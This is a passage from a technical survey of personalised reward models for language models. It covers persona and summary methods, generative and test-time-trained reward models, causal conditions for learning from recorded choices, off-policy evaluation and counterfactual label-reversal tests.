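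3. With the persona in the prompt, the system makes another ten attempts to find the past choices that work best as examples, again using the validation choices to pick the winner.

The persona and the examples then go into the reward model's prompt. Accuracy on the validation choices indicates how good they are, but the system writes only one persona and never compares it with alternatives.

This signal is noisy because users often have only 5 to 15 choices in total. Suppose four of them are used for validation and the model is guessing. The chance that at least one of ten independent attempts gets all four right is 1 − (15/16)^10, or about 48%, so a useless set of explanations could easily look perfect.

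Ryan and colleagues tested the method on real choices by 89 Chatbot Arena users and 378 PRISM participants. They kept only prompts that seemed suited to personalisation and pairs on which several language models disagreed, which makes the choices hard to predict. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, they measured these accuracies:

| Information about the user in the prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
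| None | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Persona | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

All of the gain here comes from the examples. The persona helped more with Llama 3.1 8B, where it alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 53.7% to 57.4%. The margin of error on that dataset is about four points, so the ranking of these variants is uncertain.

A pooled reward model, fine-tuned on thousands of other choices from the same two sources, scored 71.5% and 63.5%. Adding personas raised its scores by less than one point, well within the margin of error. For these users, information about what people on the platform generally like was more useful than a description of the individual.

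### Training the summariser

SynthesizeMe selects among texts written by an unmodified language model, but developers can also train the model that writes them. *RLPF* (2024) rewards a summariser when a second, fixed language model can predict the user's next activity from the summary, and the reward includes another term for the summary's length. Nam and colleagues' Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS) trains the summariser and the reward model together.

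The summariser receives a few of the user's past conversations and writes a summary z of up to 50 or 100 words. The reward model takes z, the new prompt and a response. Both models learn from the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so a summary is good if it leads the reward model to give the user's actual choice a high probability.

The reward model can minimise this loss by ordinary gradient descent. The summariser needs reinforcement learning, because the system can judge a summary only once it is complete. Suppose the reward model gives the user's actual choice a probability of 80% with one summary and 50% with another. The summariser's rewards are the logarithms of these probabilities, −0.22 and −0.69, so training makes summaries like the first more likely. Training alternates between the two models, so the summariser learns to include information the reward model can use, and the reward model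 adapts to the new summaries.

In the cats and dogs test, the untrained summariser wrote that one user preferred "short, factual information" and did not mention the animal. The trained summariser wrote that the user wanted information about cats. PLUS also did better on the bird and rabbit lovers, scoring 93.7% against 72.5% for in-context learning.

On simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty, PLUS scored 69.4%, against 58.1% for a pooled model. A reward model given each user's true type scored 69.1%, so the summaries had captured nearly everything useful. PLUS needed to train both the summariser and the reward model. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's summaries reached only 59.3%, and a summariser trained with a fixed reward model reached at most 53.5%. But the result may depend on the setup, since Wang and colleagues got only 52% from PLUS with users of the same two types,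 about two points above their pooled model.

PLUS doesn't require preference pairs as input. When the summariser received conversations containing only the chosen responses, accuracy was still 68.3%. This setup is closer to ordinary chat, where people usually see one answer at a time. The simulation was more favourable than real use, though, because a real history also contains answers that the user disliked.

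PLUS had mixed results with real people. For PRISM participants in the training data, it correctly predicted choices in new conversations 62.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for a pooled model. For new participants, it did worse than the pooled model, with 59.7% against 62.9%. The researchers suggest that the dataset is too small for the variety of preferences in it.

They also gave summaries of new participants to GPT-4o and asked it to tailor its answers. One summary that mentioned practical suggestions over lengthy explanations cut an answer from 166 words to 56. A reward model that used the participants' survey answers scored the tailored answers above the default ones 72% of the time, but a model of this kind predicted only 62% of new participants' real choices. The summaries clearly changed the answers, but the 72% is weak evidence that these people would have preferred the tailored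 ones.

### Reasoning before scoring

A generative reward model writes an analysis of the responses and then gives their scores as text. This takes more computation than producing a single number, but the model can infer what matters to the user before it scores the responses.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PersRM-R1*, trained such a model to judge how well a text matches a person's style, given as little as one sample of that person's writing. Since one sample provides no preference pairs, they built pairs around it:

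- **Matching texts** were other pieces by the same author, or copies of the sample with up to six words replaced by synonyms.
- **Contrasting texts** were pieces by other authors, loosely related or off-topic texts from a language model, or a language model's imitations of the author. The imitations are hard to reject because they share the author's more obvious habits.

A larger language model then explained and scored each pair, and the researchers kept an explanation only if the model had scored the matching text higher. They trained the reward model first to imitate these explanations and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct ranking, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format.

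The 7-billion-parameter version ranked about 94% of pairs correctly for five authors not seen in training, up from 76–78% before training. It scored 92% on types of writing it had not trained on, such as blogs and chat logs. One author built an essay on gender discrimination around his experience as a male secretary. The model identified arguing from a personal story as the main feature of his style, although its training explanations did not include that criterion.

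The labels in this experiment come from authorship and style, not from choices users made. They suit a task such as drafting an email in someone's voice, but people may not want to read the kind of text they write. Someone who sends terse messages may still want a full explanation of a medical test. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) also assumes that people want to read text like their own when it infers a user's preferences from texts that the user wrote.

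The model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) takes three of the user's past preference pairs, along with any preferences the user has stated, and writes a persona suited to the current prompt. It then lists criteria, gives each a weight and scores the responses. For one person's request for music, the model put 30% of the weight on helpfulness, 20% on factual accuracy and 10% on creativity. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, accuracy rose to 25%, creativity was dropped and openness to philosophical discussion received 15%. Reward factorisation can't adjust a user's weights from one prompt to the next.

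The model first learns from analyses by OpenAI's o3, then goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

0.5 × coverage + 1 if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one.

Another language model rates coverage, which is how well the analysis reflects the user's preferences, from 0 to 1. The user either stated these preferences or a language model inferred them from the user's history. An analysis that covers every preference but ranks the pair wrongly receives a reward of at most 0.5, while a correct ranking receives at least 1. The last round of training uses harder pairs and drops the coverage term.

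P-GenRM scored on average 2.3 points higher than a fine-tuned reward model with SynthesizeMe prompts, and 3.1 points higher than an ordinary pooled reward model, across Chatbot Arena and PRISM and two model sizes. The smallest gain, 1.4 points over SynthesizeMe with the 70B model on Chatbot Arena, is less than the standard error of either result.

Accuracy rose by about another three points when the model scored each response many times. Its analysis varies from one run to the next, so averaging removes some of the noise. The method also borrows from other people. It sorts users into 50 groups by their inferred preferences, finds the most similar users in the same group and scores the response as if for them. The final score is

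average of the scores for the user + average of the scores for similar users.

The researchers tried several combinations with the 8B model:

| Scorings for each response | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the user | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 for the user | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 for the user | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 for the user, 8 for similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| 16 for the user, 16 for similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
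| 8 for similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The reported three-point gain comes from combining 16 scorings for the user with eight similar users, the best of nine combinations the researchers tried on this benchmark. Using 32 scorings for the user alone did almost as well, so the main benefit of similar users may be to save computation. Including 16 similar users instead of eight eliminated the gain. The formula gives similar users the same total weight however many there are, so the additional ones were probably poor matches.

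Running time grew more slowly than the number of scorings, because the scorings run in parallel and share the processing of the long prompt. On eight GPUs, the Chatbot Arena test took 14 minutes with one scoring and 23 minutes with the combination of 16 and 8.

### Writing choices into the weights

Wang and colleagues proposed preference-aligned test-time training to address the failures of in-context learning. The method stores what it learns from a user's past choices in a small part of the reward model's weights, so the choices don't have to be in the prompt when the model scores a new response.

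Each layer of a language model contains a step that multiplies a vector k by a matrix W. At the last word of a response, k carries information about both the prompt and the whole response. The method gives each user their own version of W in every sixth layer. For the user's i-th preference pair, the update is

W_i = W_(i−1) + η v (k_i⁺)ᵀ − η v (k_i⁻)ᵀ.

- W_(i−1) and W_i are the matrix before and after the update. All users start from the same W₀.
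- k_i⁺ and k_i⁻ are the vectors k for the chosen and the rejected response.
- v is a vector that points towards higher reward. The method computes it from the weights of the final scoring layer with a learned linear map.
- η is the step size, which was 0.5 in the experiments.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that v times kᵀ is a matrix of the same shape as W.

When the model later scores a response with vector k, this update shifts the layer's output along v by η × (k_i⁺ · k − k_i⁻ · k). The reward therefore tends to rise if the new response is more like the chosen response than the rejected one, and to fall if it is more like the rejected one.

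Suppose k⁺ = (1, 0), k⁻ = (0, 1) and a shift of 1 along v raises the reward by 1. A new response with k = (0.8, 0.2) gains 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3, and one with k = (0.3, 0.7) loses 0.2. If the two had equal rewards before, they now differ by 0.5, so the predicted chance that the user picks the first is σ(0.5), or 62%.

The update is one step of gradient descent on an objective that is linear in W. The gradient therefore has a fixed formula, which the system can compute while processing the past choices, without the backward pass of ordinary training. The drawback of linearity is that the size of the step doesn't depend on how surprising the choice was, whereas in reward factorisation it does.

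As in meta reward modelling, the whole reward model first trains on other users. For each user, it updates W on some of their choices and minimises the loss on their other choices, so it learns to produce vectors for which the update works. On the simulated users who valued helpfulness or honesty, the method reached 75% accuracy with four past pairs, compared with 53% for in-context learning. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers replaced the objective behind the update with one designed for predicting text. The researchers did not test the method on real people.

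Scoring a batch of 32 test cases took 2.4 to 4.7 seconds. This was 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as in-context learning and 6.2 to 9.7 times as fast as fine-tuning the reward model for each user. Fine-tuning started afresh for every test case, even when the user was the same, so a service that fine-tuned once per user and reused the result would narrow that gap.

### Reading and correcting the record

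After all the updates, a user's matrix differs from the shared one only by η times v times the sum of the differences k⁺ − k⁻. The system can therefore store one vector per adapted layer for each user, and this is no easier to read than an embedding. The approaches compare as follows:

| What the system keeps | Can the user read it? | How could an error be fixed? | Cost of scoring | What gets lost |
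|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding or weights on base rewards | Rarely | More feedback | Low | Tastes that the numbers can't express |
| Past choices, placed in the prompt | Yes, but not what the model infers from them | Delete or relabel a choice | Grows with the number of choices | Choices that don't fit in the prompt |
| Persona or summary | Yes | Edit the text | Low once written | Anything the text omits |
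| Past choices, with criteria written for each prompt | Yes, including the analysis | Change the choices or stated preferences | High | Choices left out of the prompt |
| Preference-aligned weights | No | Subtract one choice's contribution | Low | Individual choices, once added together |

A readable persona is not always accurate. PRISM participants had described what they wanted from a language model. Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether the personas generated by Llama 70B strongly matched these descriptions. It found a match for 56% of the personas when given the right person's description, and for 46–47% when given a random participant's. Many of the personas must be general enough to fit almost anyone, so a user's agreement with one is weak evidence that it captures that user's own preferences.

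Nam and colleagues suggest letting people see their summaries and edit or remove parts, but they have not tested this. An edit could take effect the next time the reward model scores a response. However, the mistake could return if the system later wrote a new summary from the same history, so the system would also have to store the correction. Text also carries over between models more easily than numbers do. Personas and examples selected with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

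Ryan and colleagues imitated ChatGPT's memory by having a language model write one to five notes about the user after each interaction, then putting all the notes in the judge's prompt. On Chatbot Arena, the notes raised the judge's accuracy from 53.7% to 58.1% with Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 56.7% to 57.6% with the 70B model. On PRISM, they changed accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points.

Notes like these can also go straight into the prompt of the model that writes the answers, which personalises the answers without a reward model. But the procedure that Ryan and colleagues imitated keeps every note, whether or not it helps predict what the user will choose. SynthesizeMe and PLUS both use past choices to check this, and a list of memories would need a similar test to separate facts about a user from evidence of what that user prefers.

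## When do recorded choices show what a user would have preferred?

Every method described so far learns from a record of choices and then scores responses the user has never judged. The reliability of those scores depends on who wrote the prompts, which responses the system showed and who voted.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with potential outcomes, a standard framework in causal inference. In a drug trial, each patient has one potential outcome with the drug and another without it, and the researchers observe only one of the two. In preference learning, the treatment is a prompt with two responses, and each user has a latent answer to every possible comparison:

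L(x; a, b) = 1 if the user would choose response a over response b for prompt x, and 0 otherwise.

The answers missing from the record are the counterfactual ones.

### Three conditions

Let X, A and B be the prompt and responses that a user actually saw, and L the recorded choice. Three conditions together allow recorded choices to reveal how people would answer a given comparison:

- Consistency: L = L(X; A, B). The recorded choice is the user's latent answer to that comparison. This fails if something outside the record sways the choice, such as which response was on the left. On Arena, the left response won 34% of votes and the right one 35%, so position made little difference there.
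- No unobserved confounding: L(x; a, b) ⊥ (X, A, B) for all x, a and b, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The people who saw a comparison would answer it in the same way, on average, as the people who didn't.
- Overlap: P(X = x, A = a, B = b) > 0 for every comparison of interest. Each one has some chance of appearing in the data.

The proof takes two steps:

P(L(x; a, b) = 1) = P(L(x; a, b) = 1 | X = x, A = a, B = b) = P(L = 1 | X = x, A = a, B = b).

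The first step holds because there is no confounding, and overlap ensures there are cases to condition on. The second step follows from consistency. The last expression is a share that researchers can estimate from the data.

If a user chooses one response to a prompt over another in a share p of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first response's reward minus the second's as ln(p/(1 − p)). The choices don't determine the rewards themselves, because adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged, and that constant can differ between prompts. A reward of 4 for a poem and 2 for a recipe written for a different prompt doesn't show that the user liked the poem more.

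A personalised reward model needs the conditions to hold for each kind of user. If C stands for the relevant user characteristics, such as expertise or purpose, the target becomes P(L(x; a, b) = 1 | C = c). There must be no further confounding among users with the same C, and each kind of user must have some chance of judging each kind of comparison.

### A new occasion or the same one

These conditions are enough to predict what such users would choose if the system showed them something else. A stricter counterfactual question is whether someone who chose A over B on one past occasion would have chosen A over C at that same moment. Answering it means holding fixed everything else that influenced the choice, including mood and inattention. In their proofs, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write a choice as a function of the reward difference and a noise term U. In those terms, the responses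 change but U stays the same.

Suppose that A, B and C all have equal rewards. On a new occasion, the chance of choosing A over C is 50%. On the past occasion, it depends on where the noise comes from:

- If every comparison has its own independent noise, the chance is still 50%.
- If each response gets its own random boost, the choice of A over B suggests that A's boost was large. The chance that A also beats C is then 67%.
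- If the noise is a passing bias towards whichever response comes first, and A comes first in both comparisons, A is certain to beat C.

All three versions can produce the same Bradley–Terry probabilities for separate comparisons, so no number of such comparisons can distinguish them. A reward model usually needs to predict only new choices, which doesn't require distinguishing them. The stricter counterfactual matters for explaining why a user made one particular choice.

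### Predicting choices about unseen text

Overlap can't hold for exact wording, because almost every response is unique. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a smaller set of latent features, such as topic, accuracy and length, captures everything about the text that affects the reward. Overlap then has to hold only for combinations of these features. If the data contain short, accurate answers to medical questions, a model can predict choices about a new answer of that kind.

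Some combinations of features are rare, however. Work-related prompts mostly get formal answers, and complete answers are seldom brief. When two features nearly always occur together, the data contain little evidence about which one users care about.

The researchers tested this on UltraFeedback with a simulated user who followed a fixed rule:

reward = ¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

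The reward model was trained only on the texts and the resulting choices. The researchers built training sets of 15,000 response pairs, which varied in how strongly a response's lead in truthfulness correlated with its lead in instruction-following. They then tested each model on similar pairs and on pairs with the correlation reversed, where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

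| Correlation in training | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy with correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on similar pairs fell by less than two points, so an ordinary test would barely have detected the problem. The reversed pairs are harder, which explains why accuracy on them was nearly five points lower even without any correlation. The correlation accounts for the further fall from 64.5% to 57.8%.

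Suppose, for example, that response a leads by 2 on truthfulness and trails by 1 on instruction-following. The rule gives ¼ × 2 − ¾ × 1 = −0.25, so the user picks b, whereas a model that weighted the features equally would predict a. If a led on both features, any positive weights would predict the user's choice correctly, so the pair would provide no information about the weights. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the two features favour different responses in half of all pairs at zero correlation, but in only 14% at a correlation of 0.9. The true weights are still identifiable with unlimited data, but the model has few informative examples to learn them from. This problem is realistic, since the correlation across the whole of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

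Much of the other work on causal reward models tries to remove the influence of features that shouldn't matter. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, aim for a reward that would stay the same if an irrelevant feature, such as length, had been different. Halving a response's length without changing anything else is hard, so they use a weaker requirement and penalise differences between the rewards of short and long responses in general. This suits a pooled model that has learned to favour padding, but users of a personalised model may disagree about length, and a penalty applied to everyone would suppress a real preference.

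### When the user's purpose shapes the prompt

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar illustrate confounding with medical experts, who ask about specialised topics and get answers full of jargon. These experts are also more likely than other people to want such answers. Their expertise therefore affects both what appears in the data and which response they prefer.

Suppose that half of all users are experts, and that 90% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a dense answer to a plain one, whatever the prompt. Technical and everyday prompts are equally common, but experts write 80% of the technical ones and 20% of the everyday ones. Dense answers then win 78% of comparisons on technical prompts (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) and 42% on everyday ones. This gap arises only because experts write more of the technical prompts, but a pooled reward model would learn that technical prompts call for dense answers.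 If the researchers had assigned prompts to users at random, dense answers would have won 60% of comparisons on both kinds.

The 78% figure still predicts well as long as the same mix of people asks technical questions. It is far too high for a patient who asks one, whose chance of preferring the dense answer is 30%. Separating the data by expertise would recover the correct figures of 90% for experts and 30% for non-experts. Separation would not be enough if only experts ever asked technical questions, because the data would contain no technical comparisons by anyone else. The model would then have to assume that people's tastes in answers to everyday questions carry over to technical ones.

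Knowing who the user is solves only part of the problem, because the user's purpose can also confound the data, and that purpose varies between choices in one person's record.

The researchers' second experiment used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Annotators who judged helpfulness had mostly written requests for assistance, while those who judged harmlessness had tried to provoke harmful answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels for how each pair would fare under the other objective. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these to vary how often the prompt matched the simulated user's objective, with 30,000 training pairs each time. They compared three reward models, all of which received the objective as an input:

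- The base model adds the objective to the other inputs of a single network.
- The multihead model first turns the text into features without using the objective. It then passes them to one of two separate output networks, one for each objective.
- The adversarial model also has a network that tries to guess the objective from the features. Training minimises (reward loss − λ × guessing loss) over the reward model's parameters, which pushes the shared features to hide the objective while still predicting choices.

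The last two are meant to stop the model from treating the type of prompt as if it were the user's objective. On pairs where the prompt and the objective did not match, the accuracies were:

| Training pairs with matching prompt and objective | Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

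When the objective fully determined the type of prompt, all three models scored 64–68% on matched pairs but did little better than guessing on mismatched ones. No example showed how someone concerned with harmlessness would judge answers to an ordinary request, and neither remedy could make up for that. With a few mismatched examples, the model's design mattered a good deal. The adversarial model with 20% mismatched pairs did better than the base model with fully random ones.

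Part of the adversarial model's gain may have another source. In the 50% row, the objective is independent of the text, so the guessing network should not be able to predict it from the text, but the adversarial model still scored 0.8 points more than the multihead one.

Both remedies require knowing the user's objective. The multihead model uses it to select an output network, and the adversarial model also uses it to train the guessing network. Real users rarely state their objectives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people for the reasons behind their choices, inferring objectives from their history, and showing pairs of responses that differ in a single feature, but they did not test these suggestions.

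### How real preference data measure up

In PRISM, the dataset of live conversations used in several earlier tests, what people asked about varied with their backgrounds. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, let 1,500 participants write their own prompts and sorted most of these into 22 topics. Older people, for example, asked more about elections and travel, and women and non-binary people asked more about gender. Of the links they tested between identity and topic, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. They warn that differences in which language models people prefer may therefore partly reflect differences in what they asked about.

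People from different demographic groups also often asked about the same things. In 84% of small clusters of similar prompts, the participants were at least as diverse as a random sample. Seven religious and seven non-religious people wrote the prompts in one cluster, which asked whether God exists. People's preferences still differed when their prompts were essentially the same, so topic can't explain all of the disagreement. But demographic overlap within a cluster doesn't mean the participants had the same purpose, which PRISM measures less directly than demographics.

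PRISM's design adds another complication, because what participants saw after the opening turn depended on their own tastes. They first rated responses from up to four language models, and the model whose response they rated highest then generated all the later responses in the conversation.

Some analyses compare only responses to the same prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), for instance, fits a separate constant for each conversation, which removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers all of that conversation's ratings together, such as a generous rater or an easy question. This would change nothing in the example with the experts, because experts and other people rank the two answers to the same prompt differently.

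Arena assigns language models at random, so people's tastes don't determine which models they see. But users still write their own prompts and decide whether to vote. The estimates by Fradkin and colleagues assume that a user's tastes are independent of the prompt, an assumption that fails in the case of the experts. If it also fails on Arena, their model attributes to the prompt some preferences that belong to the people who write such prompts.

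In ordinary use, people often pick the language model themselves, so even the responses are confounded. Someone who likes concise prose may choose a model known for it and then rate its answers highly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, proved that developers can work around this with two other sources of data. They rerun each model on stored prompts to see what it would have written, and run a small experiment that assigns models at random to learn how people rate a given text. The value of model k for prompt x is then

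average of s(x, m) over the responses m that model k writes to x,

where s(x, m) is the expected rating of response m in the experiment. The large log of ordinary use isn't needed for a valid comparison, though it can make the estimates more precise. In tests on partly synthetic data and on stored summaries and code, no single way of using the log was best throughout.

The theorem requires that the user's hidden state does not affect the response once the prompt and model are fixed. This is plausible for a single reply but fails in longer conversations, where the user's reactions shape later responses. The result is also an average over everyone who sends the prompt, so an estimate for one user needs information about that user.

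### Estimating how another policy would do

Developers often want to know how users would have received a different policy without deploying it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from the log of the policy that was running, called the logging policy. The simplest approach, the direct method, fits a reward model to the log and averages its predictions for the responses the new policy would give. Any error in the reward model carries over to the estimate. Fradkin and colleagues' predicted win rates are direct-method estimates.

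Inverse propensity weighting uses the recorded feedback instead. If π₀ is the logging policy, π the new one, and yᵢ is 1 when the user liked response aᵢ to prompt xᵢ and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

(1/n) × Σᵢ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × yᵢ.

Each record counts in proportion to how much more often the new policy would have produced it than the old one did. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proves that an estimate of this form is correct on average when people rank several responses.

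Suppose a system randomly shows detailed answers 20% of the time and short ones otherwise. In 100 records, it showed 20 detailed answers, and users liked 15 of them. To estimate how often users would like the answers if the system always gave detailed ones, we weight each detailed record by 1/0.2 = 5 and each short one by 0. The estimated approval rate is 15 × 5/100 = 75%.

The terms in this average are fifteen 5s and eighty-five 0s. Their variance is 15 × 25/100 − 0.75² = 3.19, so the standard error is √(3.19/100), or about 18 percentage points. The usual 95% interval runs from 40% to 110%. It extends past 100% partly because the number of detailed answers varies by chance. If the system had shown 28 of them and users had liked 21, the same 75% approval would have produced an estimate of 105%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n corrects for this variation and reduces the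 standard error here to about 10 points.

The doubly robust method combines both approaches. It starts from the reward model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. If the reward model predicts 60% approval for every detailed answer, the correction is

5 × (15 × 0.4 − 5 × 0.6)/100 = 15 percentage points,

which again gives 75%, with a standard error of about 10 points. The method is correct on average if either the reward model or the display probabilities are right. In Bhargava and colleagues' simulations, the most accurate estimator was a doubly robust one that also ignored the order in which the system listed the responses.

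### Why it fails for one user

Now suppose that the log contains only five records from one user, who likes 75% of detailed answers. Each liked detailed answer adds 5/5, or 100 percentage points, to the estimate, so the only possible estimates are 0%, 100%, 200% and so on. There is a 44% chance that the estimate is 0%, which includes a 33% chance (0.8⁵) that the system never showed a detailed answer. Otherwise, an estimate of 0% means that the user disliked every detailed answer shown. The standard error is 80 percentage points.

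Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps estimates from exceeding 100%. But this method gives no estimate if the user saw no detailed answers, and if they saw only one, the estimate is either 0% or 100%. The doubly robust method uses the reward model's estimate of 60% when the user saw no detailed answers, but a single one still moves the estimate to 100% if the user liked it or 0% if they disliked it.

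Weighting avoids systematic error by relying on the user's own records, but five records are too few for a reliable estimate. Pooling everyone's records would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would then describe the average user. Personalised reward models compromise by assuming that users share some structure, such as a common set of base rewards. This introduces error whenever the assumption is wrong, but it keeps a single choice from determining the whole estimate.

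Successful personalisation can make the problem worse. If a system always shows a user short answers, it has no record of how that user would respond to detailed ones, and weighting can't correct for this because detailed answers had no chance of being shown. Developers can preserve overlap by occasionally showing other responses at random, provided that they record the probability of showing each response. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) derives the probabilities that give the most precise estimate of the difference between two policies. Responses that both policies would show equally often don't affect that difference, so an efficient experiment concentrates on responses that one policy would show more often than the other.

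The example above had only two kinds of answer. With whole texts, the weights become unmanageable because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If the new model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the old model did, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Most other responses get weights close to zero, so the weighted correction can almost disappear in a sample of realistic size.

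Researchers have tried to address this problem by letting feedback on one text count towards similar texts. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) represents responses as vectors and uses rated responses to correct the scores of a language model acting as judge, giving more weight to those closer to what the new model writes. Its estimates had smaller errors than those of standard methods on both synthetic and real evaluation tasks. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to learn which instructions produce the best film descriptions for each user. In tests with simulated users, the method helped most when there were many possible instructions. Both methods depend on a measure of similarity that reflects what users care about. If two answers differ mainly in tone and the measure ignores tone, feedback on one will mislead about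 the other.

### A test with real users

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) applied these methods to a chatbot that could search the web, run code on a user's health data and send emails. Seven students used it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 replies. The researchers asked what would have happened if the chatbot had always used a tool, or never had. They limited the choices to four options for tools and two for style, which avoids the huge weights that arise when each whole text is treated as a choice.

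The researchers had to estimate how likely the chatbot was to use a tool in each situation. These estimates were off by about 16 percentage points on average, and their errors directly affect the weights. On a combined score of user ratings, tool success and engagement, always using a tool scored 0.30 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.52) and never using one scored 0.04 (−0.05 to 0.20). The intervals overlap, and which policy ranks higher depends on how the score combines its parts. Never using a tool did slightly better on estimated satisfaction and on the unweighted measure of tool success and engagement.

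The estimates also differed by type of user. For people with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. For people with high literacy and low confidence, it raised estimated satisfaction by 0.5. Ozolcer and Bae conclude that a policy that looks good on average can harm particular groups. That is plausible, but the study divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. The study therefore can't separate the effect of belonging to a group from the tastes of one student.

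### When choices misrepresent preferences

All of these methods try to recover what a user would have chosen. But a user who misjudges how well the responses turn out may not choose what serves them best. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a mathematical model of a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns from the results. An observer sees the choices but not the results.

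Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user overlooks a quarter of all successes. To this user, they seem to succeed 60% and 30% of the time. An unbiased user whose options actually succeed 60% and 30% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, however many choices are recorded. Biechy and colleagues proved that no method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart. The harm is limited in this example because both users still rank the options correctly.

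Confirmation bias is more damaging. If users discount the failures of an option they already believe in, they may keep choosing it forever even if it is inferior, and their record will look like a strong preference for it. Whether choices alone can reveal this bias is still an open question. An observer who can intervene can provably detect it by making the favoured option fail several times in a row, since an unbiased user will give up on the option but a sufficiently biased one will keep choosing it. The evidence is limited to proofs and simulations, and a developer who tried this on real people would have to give them bad results on purpose.

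## How are counterfactuals used to test and train personalised models?

Researchers can give a personalised model the same prompt and responses twice, changing only the evidence about the user. Any difference between the two outputs is the effect of that change on the model, though it may not match how people actually differ. Users are harder to experiment on, because nobody can return them to a past choice and show them a different answer.

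Such tests can show that a model ignores the user's history even when its ordinary accuracy is high. If 80% of users prefer the same response in a typical pair, a model can score 80% without using the history, but its predictions will not change when the history does.

### Reversing the labels on past choices

Wang and colleagues, who developed preference-aligned test-time training, ran a counterfactual test on personalised reward models. Each case had four past preference pairs from a simulated user and a new pair for which the model had to predict the user's preference. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on selected past pairs, left the text unchanged and reran the model.

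Even a perfect model would not always change its prediction when a user's history is reversed. If one of the new responses is plainly wrong, someone with the opposite history would probably reject it too. The ideal rate of change for real people is below 100%, but nobody knows its exact value. Simulated users follow known rules, so Wang and colleagues could remove the unclear cases. They kept a reversed history only if at least one simulated user could have produced it and every such user would prefer the other response in the new pair, so the ideal rate in this test is 100%.

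Of the predictions that were initially correct, the reversal changed 14.05% for in-context reward models and 77.81% for preference-aligned test-time training. These are averages over three simulated datasets and two small models, with roughly half a billion and one billion parameters.

Differences in accuracy account for much of this gap. Suppose that a model follows the labels correctly in a share f of cases. In the rest, it gives an answer that doesn't depend on the labels and is right half the time. Then

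accuracy = f + (1 − f)/2, and rate of change = f / accuracy.

In-context learning with the smaller model was 53.3% accurate for users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. This implies an f of 6.7% and a rate of change of 12.5%, but the actual rate was 6.8%. Test-time training was 75.4% accurate, which implies a rate of change of 67%.

The reversal test helps explain the low accuracy. A model that reacted to the labels but misread them at random would also be right about half the time, but reversing the labels would change about half of its predictions. The in-context models barely reacted to the labels. Telling the smaller one to pay attention to them raised the rate of changed predictions from 6.8% to 9.0% with two types of user, but lowered it from 20.8% to 8.2% with four.

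The strong reaction of test-time training follows partly from its construction. Its update to a user's weights is a sum of differences between chosen and rejected responses, so swapping every label turns the update into its exact negative. Let M be the reward gap between the two new responses before the update, and D the change in the gap that the update causes. The gap becomes

M + D with the original labels, and M − D with every label reversed.

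Wang and colleagues proved this for a simplified model with a single layer. If M is 0.4 and D is 1, reversal moves the gap from 1.4 to −0.6 and the prediction changes. If M is 1.2 and D is 0.5, the gap moves from 1.7 to 0.7 and the prediction stays the same. Training determines how large D is relative to M, but D changes sign without any learning. This would happen even in a model that misjudged every user, so a strong reaction is encouraging only if accuracy is also high. Swap-guided preference learning builds a similar mirror pattern into its user embeddings.

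### Making each response right for someone

A test can also be designed so that a model gains no advantage from knowing what most people like. *In-Context Personalized Alignment with Feedback History under Counterfactual Evaluation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a synthetic test in which any of the candidate responses can be the preferred one, depending on the user. The model has to work out the user's preferences from past feedback in its prompt.

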